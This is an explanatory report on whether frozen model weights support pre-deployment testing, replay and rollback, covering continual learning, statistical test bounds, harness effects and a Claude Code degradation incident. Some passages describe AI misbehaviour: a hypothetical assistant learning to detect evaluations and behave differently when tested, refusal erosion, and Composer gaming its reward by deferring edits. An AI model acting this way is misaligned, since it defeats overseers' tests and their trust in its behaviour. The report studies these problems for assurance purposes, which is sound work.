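# Fixed model weights as a basis for pre-deployment testing, reproducibility and rollback

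## What is frozen in a deployed AI model and what is not

Most AI models in public use have fixed weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training and which stay the same while it serves users. To change them, a developer trains a new version and releases it separately. Several safety practices depend on fixed weights. Testers examine a model before release and treat the results as evidence about the model people will use. After an incident, investigators can run the same model again on the same input. If a new version causes problems, the developer can restore the old one. Researchers disagree about how far fixed weights alone can support these practices, because many other things shape what a user gets from an AI product, and most of them can change without a new release.

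### From weights to text

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a machine learning model as large sets of numbers plus the code that interprets them. These numbers are called weights or parameters. Strictly, the parameters include both weights and biases (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), but in discussions of release and safety "weights" usually covers both. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Training adjusts a model's weights little by little until the model predicts well. After that, the weights and the architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine) determine how the model turns an input into probabilities.

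A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. A training run can produce many checkpoints, and a release normally ships one of them. Frozen weights do not change while the model serves users, so any change to them comes in a new release.

A language model repeats a single operation. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The network first produces a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

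p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set without changing the weights. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, all four probabilities are between 0.23 and 0.27. The same weights and logits can therefore make one word nearly certain or all four about equally likely, depending on the temperature.

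The sampling code then draws a random number and uses it to pick a token. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.30 falls within the 0.44 that belongs to "all", while a draw of 0.60 picks "the". Computers generate these numbers from a starting value, the random seed, and the same seed gives the same series. The code adds the chosen token to the text and the whole computation runs again, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which in principle makes the output repeatable, though rounding differences in the serving hardware can still change it.

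Processing a prompt does not change the model's weights. A prompt changes only the context and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes to produce its answer. A model can pick up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but its weights stay the same.

### How developers train, freeze and replace a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they refine the base model, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They build the model into a product, release it, and finally monitor and update it.

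*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, gives a shorter version of this life cycle: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Its example is an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Developers train CodeBot on code up to some date, freeze its weights, and evaluate its capability and safety before deployment. Users then work with the frozen CodeBot for months while the developers gather feedback, train a second version, evaluate it, and replace the first version with it.

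Developers update frozen models through separate releases, and can use user conversations to do so. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on customers' conversations unless they opt out. According to the Initiative, this training goes into a later version, and the model answering a user does not learn from the exchange.

When a new model version replaces an old one, a regression is a case that the old version handled well and the new one handles badly. If the regressions are serious, the developer may do a rollback, which returns users to the old version. Replay means running a logged interaction again on a stored checkpoint, for instance to find out why something went wrong. A pinned version is a dated or otherwise fixed model version that customers can keep calling after newer ones are released.

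A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed set of weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to releasing new weights under a new model ID rather than updating the weights behind an existing one. But "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a single fixed snapshot. The public knows less about many other products. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that outsiders have little information about how often developers update their models, so the claim that a model has not changed since yesterday often rests on the developer's word.

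The alternative to this life cycle is the in-service weight update, in which a deployed model's weights change as it learns from use. A CodeBot that learned this way would adjust its weights whenever users accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions. After six months, its weights would differ from those of the model the evaluators tested, and its behavior might differ too. Drift is the gap that opens over time between a model's current behavior and the behavior that evaluators tested. In-service updates are still mostly a prospect. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that such learning had not arrived at scale in frontier models, and *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post proposing research projects on the subject, also treats continual learning as a capability that language models largely lack.

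### The parts of a deployed configuration

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Testers and users may therefore mean different things by "the model". "Deployed configuration" covers everything that shapes what users get: the weights, the serving stack, the sampling settings, the system prompt, the harness, the stored memory, and any filters and routing around them. Different people control these parts, and comparing weight files detects changes in very few of them.

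| Part | What it is | Who can change it | Would the weight file show the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The developer; for a downloadable model, anyone with a copy | Yes |
| Serving stack | Hardware, compiled code, numerical precision and sampling code that run the checkpoint | Whoever hosts the model | No, unless the host stores the weights at a different precision |
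| Router and safety filters | Software that directs requests to a model and blocks harmful inputs or outputs | The provider of the service | No |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and similar choices | The provider, and customers where the provider lets them | No |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's text | The company that builds the product | No |
| Harness | Software that manages the model's context, tools and memory | The product's builder, and in part the user | No |
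| Stored memory | Notes and documents that carry over between sessions | The user, the product's builder, or the model through its tools | No |

The exception in the second row is quantization, which means storing weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. Someone with both the original and quantized files could tell them apart, but a customer who reaches the model only over the internet has neither file to compare.

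Several of these parts change in ordinary practice. Anthropic makes an unusually explicit promise about weights, but tells customers that it does not extend to behavior. The company warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay fixed, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. If a customer notices an unexpected difference in a previously stable model, Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

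Control over a setting can also pass from one party to another. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, lists temperature and two related sampling parameters as no longer supported on Claude Opus 4.7. Customers who used to set a low temperature for steadier answers can no longer do so with this model, at least through OpenRouter.

System prompts can be long and consequential. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the one for Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long and included instructions on tone, formatting and weapons. The harness is also configurable. Anthropic's *Model configuration* shows users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, how to set the model, effort level, context length and the point at which the software compacts a long conversation. Two people running the same weights in Claude Code may therefore see quite different behavior.

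### Four levels of change after release

When a programmer tells a coding assistant to indent with tabs, what happens to that preference depends on the system's design. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities into a frozen baseline and three levels of continual learning.

In a frozen system (CL0), each query is handled independently, so the programmer has to repeat the request every time. With in-context learning (CL1), the preference lasts as long as the session, because the earlier turns remain in the text the model reads. With storage-based learning (CL2), the assistant writes the preference to a file, which the harness loads at the start of the next session. With parameter-based learning (CL3), the experience changes the system's parameters. A system can combine levels. At CL2 and CL3, it can learn separately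 for each user or pool what it learns from everyone.

Many people already use CL2. The assistant behaves differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday, even though its weights are identical, because a changed line in a text file enters its context and makes "tabs" more probable. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* presents Claude Code as a good example because it keeps its memories in natural language that people can edit freely. If the line is wrong, the programmer can delete it, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that there is no comparably reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

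Pacchiardi and colleagues formalize the scheme by writing z(s,t) for the system's internal state after turn t of session s. This state may include past inputs and outputs, memories and weights. The system draws its output to an input x from the distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system, the state keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on x. At the other levels, the state can change, so the same input can lead to a different distribution, and two copies of one release that serve different people will gradually diverge. The scheme excludes new releases by the developer and one-off fine-tuning by a user because neither is continuous or automatic.

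The paper calls only CL0 "frozen". From here on, "frozen weights" covers CL0, CL1 and CL2, because the weights do not change during service at any of these levels. Any chatbot that takes account of the user's previous message is already at CL1, so hardly any popular products are frozen in the narrow sense, but nearly all are in the wide sense. CL3 is slightly broader than in-service weight updates because it also includes systems that alter the architecture of an agent (a system that acts through tools).

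The term "continual learning" is also used in different ways. The Initiative uses it only for changes to the weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a frozen model reasoning over a temporary context is not in itself continual learning, because nothing persistently updates the complete learning system. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) takes a broader view and describes capability as having moved from the parameters into external memory and the context window. The broader sense is more useful for questions of assurance, which concern changes in behavior whatever their cause. Continual learning here therefore means learning from experience after deployment, whether in context, in stored memory or in the weights.

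An agent's behavior can change while its model's weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent built on Mistral Large on 97 tasks, with four attempts at each. Without memory, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With a memory store that changed in response to feedback, the better of two designs added 10.6 percentage points (interval 5.7 to 15.7), raising the success rate to about 17%. The other design added 3.9 points. The advantage disappeared on the strictest measure, which counts a task only if all four attempts succeed, so memory made success more frequent but not dependable. Even so, testing the model without memory would have underestimated the success rate of the better design by a factor of 2.6.

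Memory outside the weights has limits that give developers a practical motive to move toward CL3, which is largely a research subject at present. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) turned standard benchmarks into sequences of changing tasks and compared several ways of adapting to them. Methods that revise the prompt fitted each new stage quickly but did worse on later ones. Distillation-based methods, which train a model on generated outputs, accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. These results suggest that no single place to store what a model learns suits every kind of change. *Continual Learning in Transition* adds that ever longer contexts will run into a bottleneck on long tasks.

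### Three views of what frozen weights are worth

Some argue that much of today's assurance depends on frozen weights, because they keep the model people use the same as the one evaluators tested. Others argue that assurance must cover more than the weights, because prompts, harnesses, memory and serving code can all change behavior while the weights stay the same. A third group accepts that models may safely change in service if developers and evaluators govern the change and keep testing as it happens.

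## The case for testing a model whose weights no longer change

The view that much of today's assurance depends on frozen weights rests on a short argument:

1. Before release, evaluators test a model, M.
2. M is the model that the developer ships.
3. M does not change while people use it.
4. So what the evaluators found out about M holds for users until the next release.

Only premise 3 is a fact about weights, and it is true of nearly every current product. Premise 2 is an assumption about the developer, who might train the model a little further after the tests or serve a quantized copy. The conclusion also requires that M behave in use as it did in testing, an assumption the argument usually omits. That depends on whether users' requests resemble the test prompts, and on the system prompt, harness and memory around the model. So freezing the weights prevents only one of the several ways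 a test result can go out of date. The case for the view is that changes to the weights would be the hardest of these to handle by other means.

### How evaluations of a changing model expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the argument with a government AI safety institute that evaluates a model, M, and reports on its capabilities and risks before the developer decides whether to deploy it. The institute might test whether M can give meaningful help to someone developing a biological weapon. If M is frozen, the answer remains valid until the next version. If M keeps learning after deployment, the evaluation has what the Initiative calls a "half-life", because users soon interact with M′ and then M″, and the report describes a model that nobody uses any more.

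The Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, its invented coding assistant. In testing, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Then it learns from its users for six months, which can change its behavior in three ways without an attacker. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about exploiting them (capability drift). Other users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and it refuses less often (refusal erosion). It may also learn to recognize signs of a test, such as formal queries and systematic probing, and behave more cautiously when it sees them (evaluation detection).

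Capability drift and refusal erosion are good reasons to freeze the weights. Evaluation detection is a weaker one, because a model can learn to recognize tests during its original training, and freezing it then only keeps that tendency from growing after deployment. The scenarios are also thought experiments. The term "half-life" suggests decay at a known rate, but the Initiative gives no rate.

More frequent testing may not solve this problem, because a model that learns from its interactions also learns from its tests. The Initiative warns that it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Chan raises the same worry in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk from 2025 and 2026, and adds that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. Evaluators can run the same test on a frozen model as often as they like without teaching it anything.

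Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor, partly resembles CodeBot. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer on users' reactions to its work and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each checkpoint goes through a set of evaluations before release, so Composer is still frozen between releases, but only briefly. Data collection, training and testing all have to fit into those five hours, and it is hard to see how there would be time for expert testing for dangerous capabilities.

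Composer also picked up unintended habits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it earned no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Refusals erode through the same mechanism, and the evaluations before each release apparently did not stop Composer from learning to put off edits.

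### Safety training as the last change to the weights

Freezing the weights also preserves the effects of safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. A developer trains a model to be capable, trains it to behave safely, checks the result and freezes the weights, so no later training can undo the safety training. If the model keeps learning after deployment, what it learns from its users comes after the safety training and could undo it.

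The post compares this kind of deployment to an extra round of training in which the objective changes to doing the job well and nobody has selected the data with safety in mind. It gives the analogy of a worker paid by the billable hour who gradually becomes less honest about how the hours were spent. The Initiative adds that a model's skills and refusals are stored in the same weights, and nothing protects the refusals from new learning. Chan notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training.

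Fixed weights also help preserve safety work done at the very start of training. Some developers remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, which works only if the model doesn't learn that material later. A frozen model can still read it in context, but can take in and combine only a limited amount that way. A model that kept learning after deployment could absorb much more. The developer could filter what it learns, but the post points out that an attacker might feed it harmful examples one at a time, which are harder to catch than a complete dataset submitted to a fine-tuning service.

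In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche describes a less obvious way to lose the benefit of safety training. Developers train a model to refuse requests based on the concepts it has at the time. If later learning changes what the model counts as deception or harm, it may no longer refuse the same request, even though it was never trained to comply. This is speculative, but it would be hard to detect by testing only whether the model still refused the old examples.

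Part of the last-mover argument applies to memory as well as weights. According to the post, auditing will probably become harder once a model carries months of accumulated memories, because auditors cannot easily build a realistic imitation of them before release. This problem arises even when the weights are frozen, but an operator can then delete the memories and get the tested model back. The post also expresses cautious optimism about audits where updates are limited in size and stored as text.

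### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose evaluators run n independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to tests that try to provoke harmful output. No failures in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, gives a bound of 0.57%.

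A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate still allows 1,000 failures per million responses. The bound is a limit, not an estimate, so the actual rate may be lower.

Now suppose the model changes after the tests. Let P(x, y) be the probability of prompt x and response y under the tested model, and Q(x, y) the same probability for the model in use. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − Q(x, y)|

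with the sum running over all pairs of prompt and response. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. Failure is one such event, so its probability can have risen by at most d:

failure rate in use ≤ 3/n + d

If d is 0.5%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. Further testing of the original model then barely lowers the bound, because the drift term d does not shrink as n grows.

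| Clean tests before release | Bound with no drift | Bound with d = 0.5% | Bound with d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 5.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.501% | 5.001% |

Drift also accumulates. If each of 50 updates moves the model by at most 0.1%, the total can reach 5%. At Cursor's fastest pace, 50 updates would take about ten days. Cursor retests every checkpoint, so it does not have to rely on an old bound, but a developer who tested only once could conclude very little about the updated model from the original result.

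These are worst cases, because the formula allows for every changed response turning from a success into a failure. Real learning may well make failures rarer. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives some idea of the gap between such bounds and actual results, in a field where a model's predictions stand in for experiments. An additive bound of this kind was already useless at a distance of 0.033, yet the approvals studied remained valid until the distance reached about 0.2. The paper still recommends treating an approval as void once the distribution drifts and obtaining a new one, because nobody can observe the distance in practice.

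### What the calculation assumes

The 0.1% figure depends on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as users' requests. Kaur points out that without some link between the two, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures might all come from kinds of requests that the tests barely covered. Freezing the weights doesn't solve this, because d grows if the mix of requests shifts, even though the model is the same.

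The tests also have to be independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families built from one template. In Kaur's example, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each family reduce the effective sample to about 29% of its nominal size. 3,000 tests then count as roughly 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur offers this correction as an approximation. When an expert adapts each attack to the model's last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it took.

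Calculating the drift term requires knowing d. Frozen weights contribute exactly zero to d, but once the weights change, someone has to estimate their contribution. For a model that gives one definite answer to each input, Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, offers a good method, which is to run the old and new models on the same traffic and count how often they differ. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the two models' failure rates cannot differ by more than the rate at which they disagree, and measuring disagreement takes no human labels. The guarantees do not extend to open-ended text that a judge has to grade.

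Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested the limits of this approach with language models. Before training an update, they declared which inputs it was supposed to affect, then measured how many decisions it changed on other inputs. Ordinary narrow updates changed many of these decisions. With a method that keeps the new model's answers close to the old one's, they could certify that changes outside the declared area stayed below 5%. This is a strong result for multiple-choice questions, but 5% is ten times the drift in the worked example.

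No update could be certified on open-ended chat. Grouping the same requests differently on the hardware changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's responses. Two runs can differ without any shift in the underlying distribution, since one distribution can produce many answers, but a true shift of 0.5% would be very hard to detect under that much noise.

Waiting for failures to show up does not work much better. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that decline to answer when they are unsure, simulated a 2.5% change in how inputs related to outcomes. Monitoring detected the change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. Retesting is also limited when failures are rare, because 2,000 sampled responses per model typically contain no failures before or after fine-tuning, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026).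 Each clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but comparing the two doesn't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

### Pooling evidence across users

When everyone uses the same frozen weights, what one user learns about them applies to everyone else. Suppose 1,000 users each check 100 typical responses and find no failures. If they share one model, they have 100,000 clean tests, which put an upper bound of 0.003% on its failure rate. If each user's model has learned separately, the 100,000 results still limit the average failure rate across the models, but a single bad copy could easily go unnoticed. A user who wants to know about their own copy has only 100 tests and a bound of about 3%.

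If in-service learning becomes common, separate models may too. Chan asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company with its own model updating every minute, or half the world's adults with a personal assistant that learns about their lives. Law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) observes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article on regulation, that there would then be at least as many models as users. A developer could instead apply the same updates for everybody. Users would then share a model at any given moment, but reports from last month would concern an earlier one.

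User reports are a poor substitute for the 100 careful checks in the example. Most people never report anything, so a lack of reports doesn't show that nothing went wrong. Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

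Pooling is much more useful for showing that a failure is possible. If one user finds a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a frozen model, and an investigator reproduces it, the finding applies to the model everyone is using. Kaur notes that a reproduced failure can be strong evidence that a model is capable of something, whereas a clean result provides almost no evidence either way if the behavior is rare. Sharing a model also has a drawback here, because an attacker who finds the prompt can use it against every copy. But the developer has only one model to investigate, and a fix that works on it will work for everyone.

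### The objection that the tests are poor anyway

If benchmark prompts look little like real requests, and some models behave differently when they detect a test, freezing the weights may only preserve a test result that was never very informative.

The quality of a test depends partly on what it is for. Kaur calculates how many tests a model with a given harm rate would have to take before its chance of passing them all fell below 5%. For a harm rate of 1%, the number is 299, and seven of the eight public test suites in the paper are larger than that. For 0.1% it is 2,995, which is more than any of the suites contain, and for one in 100,000 it is almost 300,000. Existing tests can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare catastrophic ones. Better methods would help more than bigger benchmarks. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign that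 succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence, if it fails once, as about 4,400 ordinary prompts.

Fixed weights are necessary for a valid test result, but not sufficient. If a frozen model is tested badly, someone can run a better test later, and the new findings add to the old ones because both concern the same weights. If the model keeps changing, even an excellent test starts to go out of date as soon as it ends.

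The argument requires a limit on how much the model has changed, and freezing the weights reduces their contribution to that change to zero. A freeze is not strictly necessary, because a developer who could show that d stayed below 0.5% through every update would still have a usable result. For open-ended chat, however, Usama and Qadir could not establish even a 5% limit for a single update.

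## The case for treating the whole deployed configuration as the thing to test

Nobody uses model weights by themselves, even when the weights are frozen. On the second view, a test result therefore applies to the whole deployed configuration that produced it, and a developer who vouches only for the weights is vouching for just one component of that configuration.

Safety documents do not always make clear whether they cover the model alone or the whole deployed configuration. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals of its own. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety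 Decisions* (2026) makes the distinction explicit with an example in which a company called RobotCorp builds an agent on Gemini 2.5 and vouches for its own configured instance, not the underlying model. The paper adds that the system description should record how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks in the spring of 2026 that the coding assistant had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes, none of which changed the model's weights.

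On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the interface seemed frozen. Users found the assistant less intelligent at medium effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. The company reversed the change on April 7.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for previous edits remain available to it. To make idle sessions quicker to resume, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. The model kept working without the reasons for its earlier actions, and users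 saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, and the limit was one of several remedies. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the model's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

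Anthropic's internal evaluations had shown that the lower effort setting slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened delays, but Anthropic misjudged how users would feel about that trade. The caching bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but at least one user routinely worked in such idle sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions.

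Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it had chosen. Engineers ran broader evaluations only during the investigation, when they removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation. If the score rises when a line is removed, that line was lowering it. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Ablation can miss the harm when two lines do the same damage, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

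A drop of 3% is also close to the limit of what agent tests can detect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on another benchmark when only the computing resources changed, and advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points. The postmortem gives no margin of error for its 3%. The drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but engineers who try many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by luck.

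### Whether fixed weights helped the diagnosis

Defenders of the first view can reply that fixed weights narrowed the search. Anthropic does not change the weights behind a model ID, so the cause had to lie elsewhere. The company also says it could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer were unaffected, which was worth checking because infrastructure bugs had degraded Claude's responses in 2025. That left the product's own software and settings, where engineers could read and reverse each cause once they had found it. If the weights had also been learning from users, any of a long series of updates might have caused the same complaints, and engineers could not have reversed such an update by deleting a line of text.

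It is unclear how much time this saved. The period from early March, when Anthropic began investigating, to the last fix on April 20 overstates how hard the diagnosis was, because the company knew about the effort setting all along and the length limit was live for only four days. The caching bug is a better indication, and it took more than a week to find even with the weights already ruled out. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the changes reached different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a vague general decline. There was also a lot left to search, as Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 between the fixes of April 10 and April 20.

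The fixed weights were less useful to people outside Anthropic, who had only the company's word that the weights had not changed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers who notice a decline after a harness update typically blame the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from researching before it edited to editing first. The symptoms she described fit the causes Anthropic later named, but they would also have fit a change in the weights. InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, which users can see only in detailed logs. In that case, knowing that the weights have not changed is not enough to establish which model handled a task.

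### How much the harness matters

Three harmful changes in one product do not show that harnesses matter much in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the choice of harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness.

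Most such comparisons run each combination only once, so some of the difference may be noise. To measure this noise, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. But some differences were real and larger. With one model, the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue answers cut off at the output limit. It led one of them by 14 points with another model.

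The same caution applies to changes within one harness. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, and the share of bugs solved ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend. They attribute the fluctuations to the releases. However, they tested each release on only 50 tasks, run twice each, and 12.3% of tasks had a different result the second time. At that rate, chance alone would produce a range of about 10 percentage points across 35 identical releases. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences in token use. One release, a day after its predecessor, used 52% more tokens per task without solving more bugs, and it passed every automated check.

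Liu and Han's results weaken the claim that the harness usually dominates, but they don't show that testing the weights alone is enough. A result from one harness will often carry over to another, but nobody can tell in advance which pairings are the exceptions. Safety results may also change much more between harnesses than coding scores do. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) cite a preliminary OpenAI measurement in which a production harness and system prompt cut the tendency to compromise systems outside the task more than 100-fold. A test in a research harness can therefore make a product look more dangerous than it is.

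### Capability that other people add

Outsiders can also build a configuration that the developer never tested. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the resulting improvements "non-model gains" because they do not come from a better base model. Governance centered on models is based on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do, so a developer can find dangerous capabilities before release and guard against them. That works only if the developer's tests bring out roughly the same capabilities that users later will.

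The paper describes three ways users can get more out of a model. Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. One technique made a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and similar additions. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first of its kind to discover a zero-day, a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from things the developer does not have, such as classified data or a government's weapons expertise, which makes it the hardest to estimate. These additions cost far less than training a frontier model, and once somebody publishes how to build a scaffold, anyone can copy it.

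Systems gains are not as separate from the weights as their name suggests. Goemans and colleagues count narrow fine-tuning as a systems gain, although it changes the weights, and list continual learning as a possible future source of non-model gains.

They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and similar successes used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model remains the best place to intervene. They answer that cheap additions let more people reach a dangerous level, even if the highest level still depends on the frontier model. They want to add to model-level governance, not replace it, and accept that most products built on a model do not meaningfully extend its capabilities. This limit is sensible because without it every language-learning app would need a frontier safety evaluation.

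Anthropic chose Claude Code's default effort, caching code and prompt, so it could have listed and tested them together. Non-model gains need a different remedy, because no developer can list the scaffolds that other people will build later. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, and testing again after release as new techniques appear. Where a product adds substantial capability, they would give its provider some of the responsibility for evaluating it.

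### Writing the configuration down

A company that controls its configuration can pin it with a manifest, a list that identifies the exact version of every part. For files, the usual identifier is a hash, a short string computed from the contents. Changing one character of a system prompt gives a completely different hash, so two people can check that they have the same text by comparing hashes.

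Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that calls another developer's model over the internet. Its manifest might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

| Part | Entry | Tests after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, main agent | Model-A, snapshot 2026-09-14, with the provider's signed statement | All tests, including dangerous capabilities |
| Weights, subagents | Model-A-Small, snapshot 2026-07-02, with the same kind of statement | All tests for the tasks it handles |
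| Serving stack, router and filters | Undisclosed by the provider | A small fixed test set every night, because changes come unannounced |
| Effort and sampling | Effort high; temperature at the provider's default | Full quality tests |
| System prompt | Hash 7c1e… | Quality and refusal tests, with each new line removed in turn |
| Harness | Version 3.4.2, hash 09bd… | Fixed regression tests; resumed sessions too if context handling changed |
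| Tools and permissions | Hash e52a… of the tool list and approval rules | Tests for actions outside the task |
| Stored memory | Hash at the start of each session; the agent may write to one notes file | Periodic tests with typical notes loaded |

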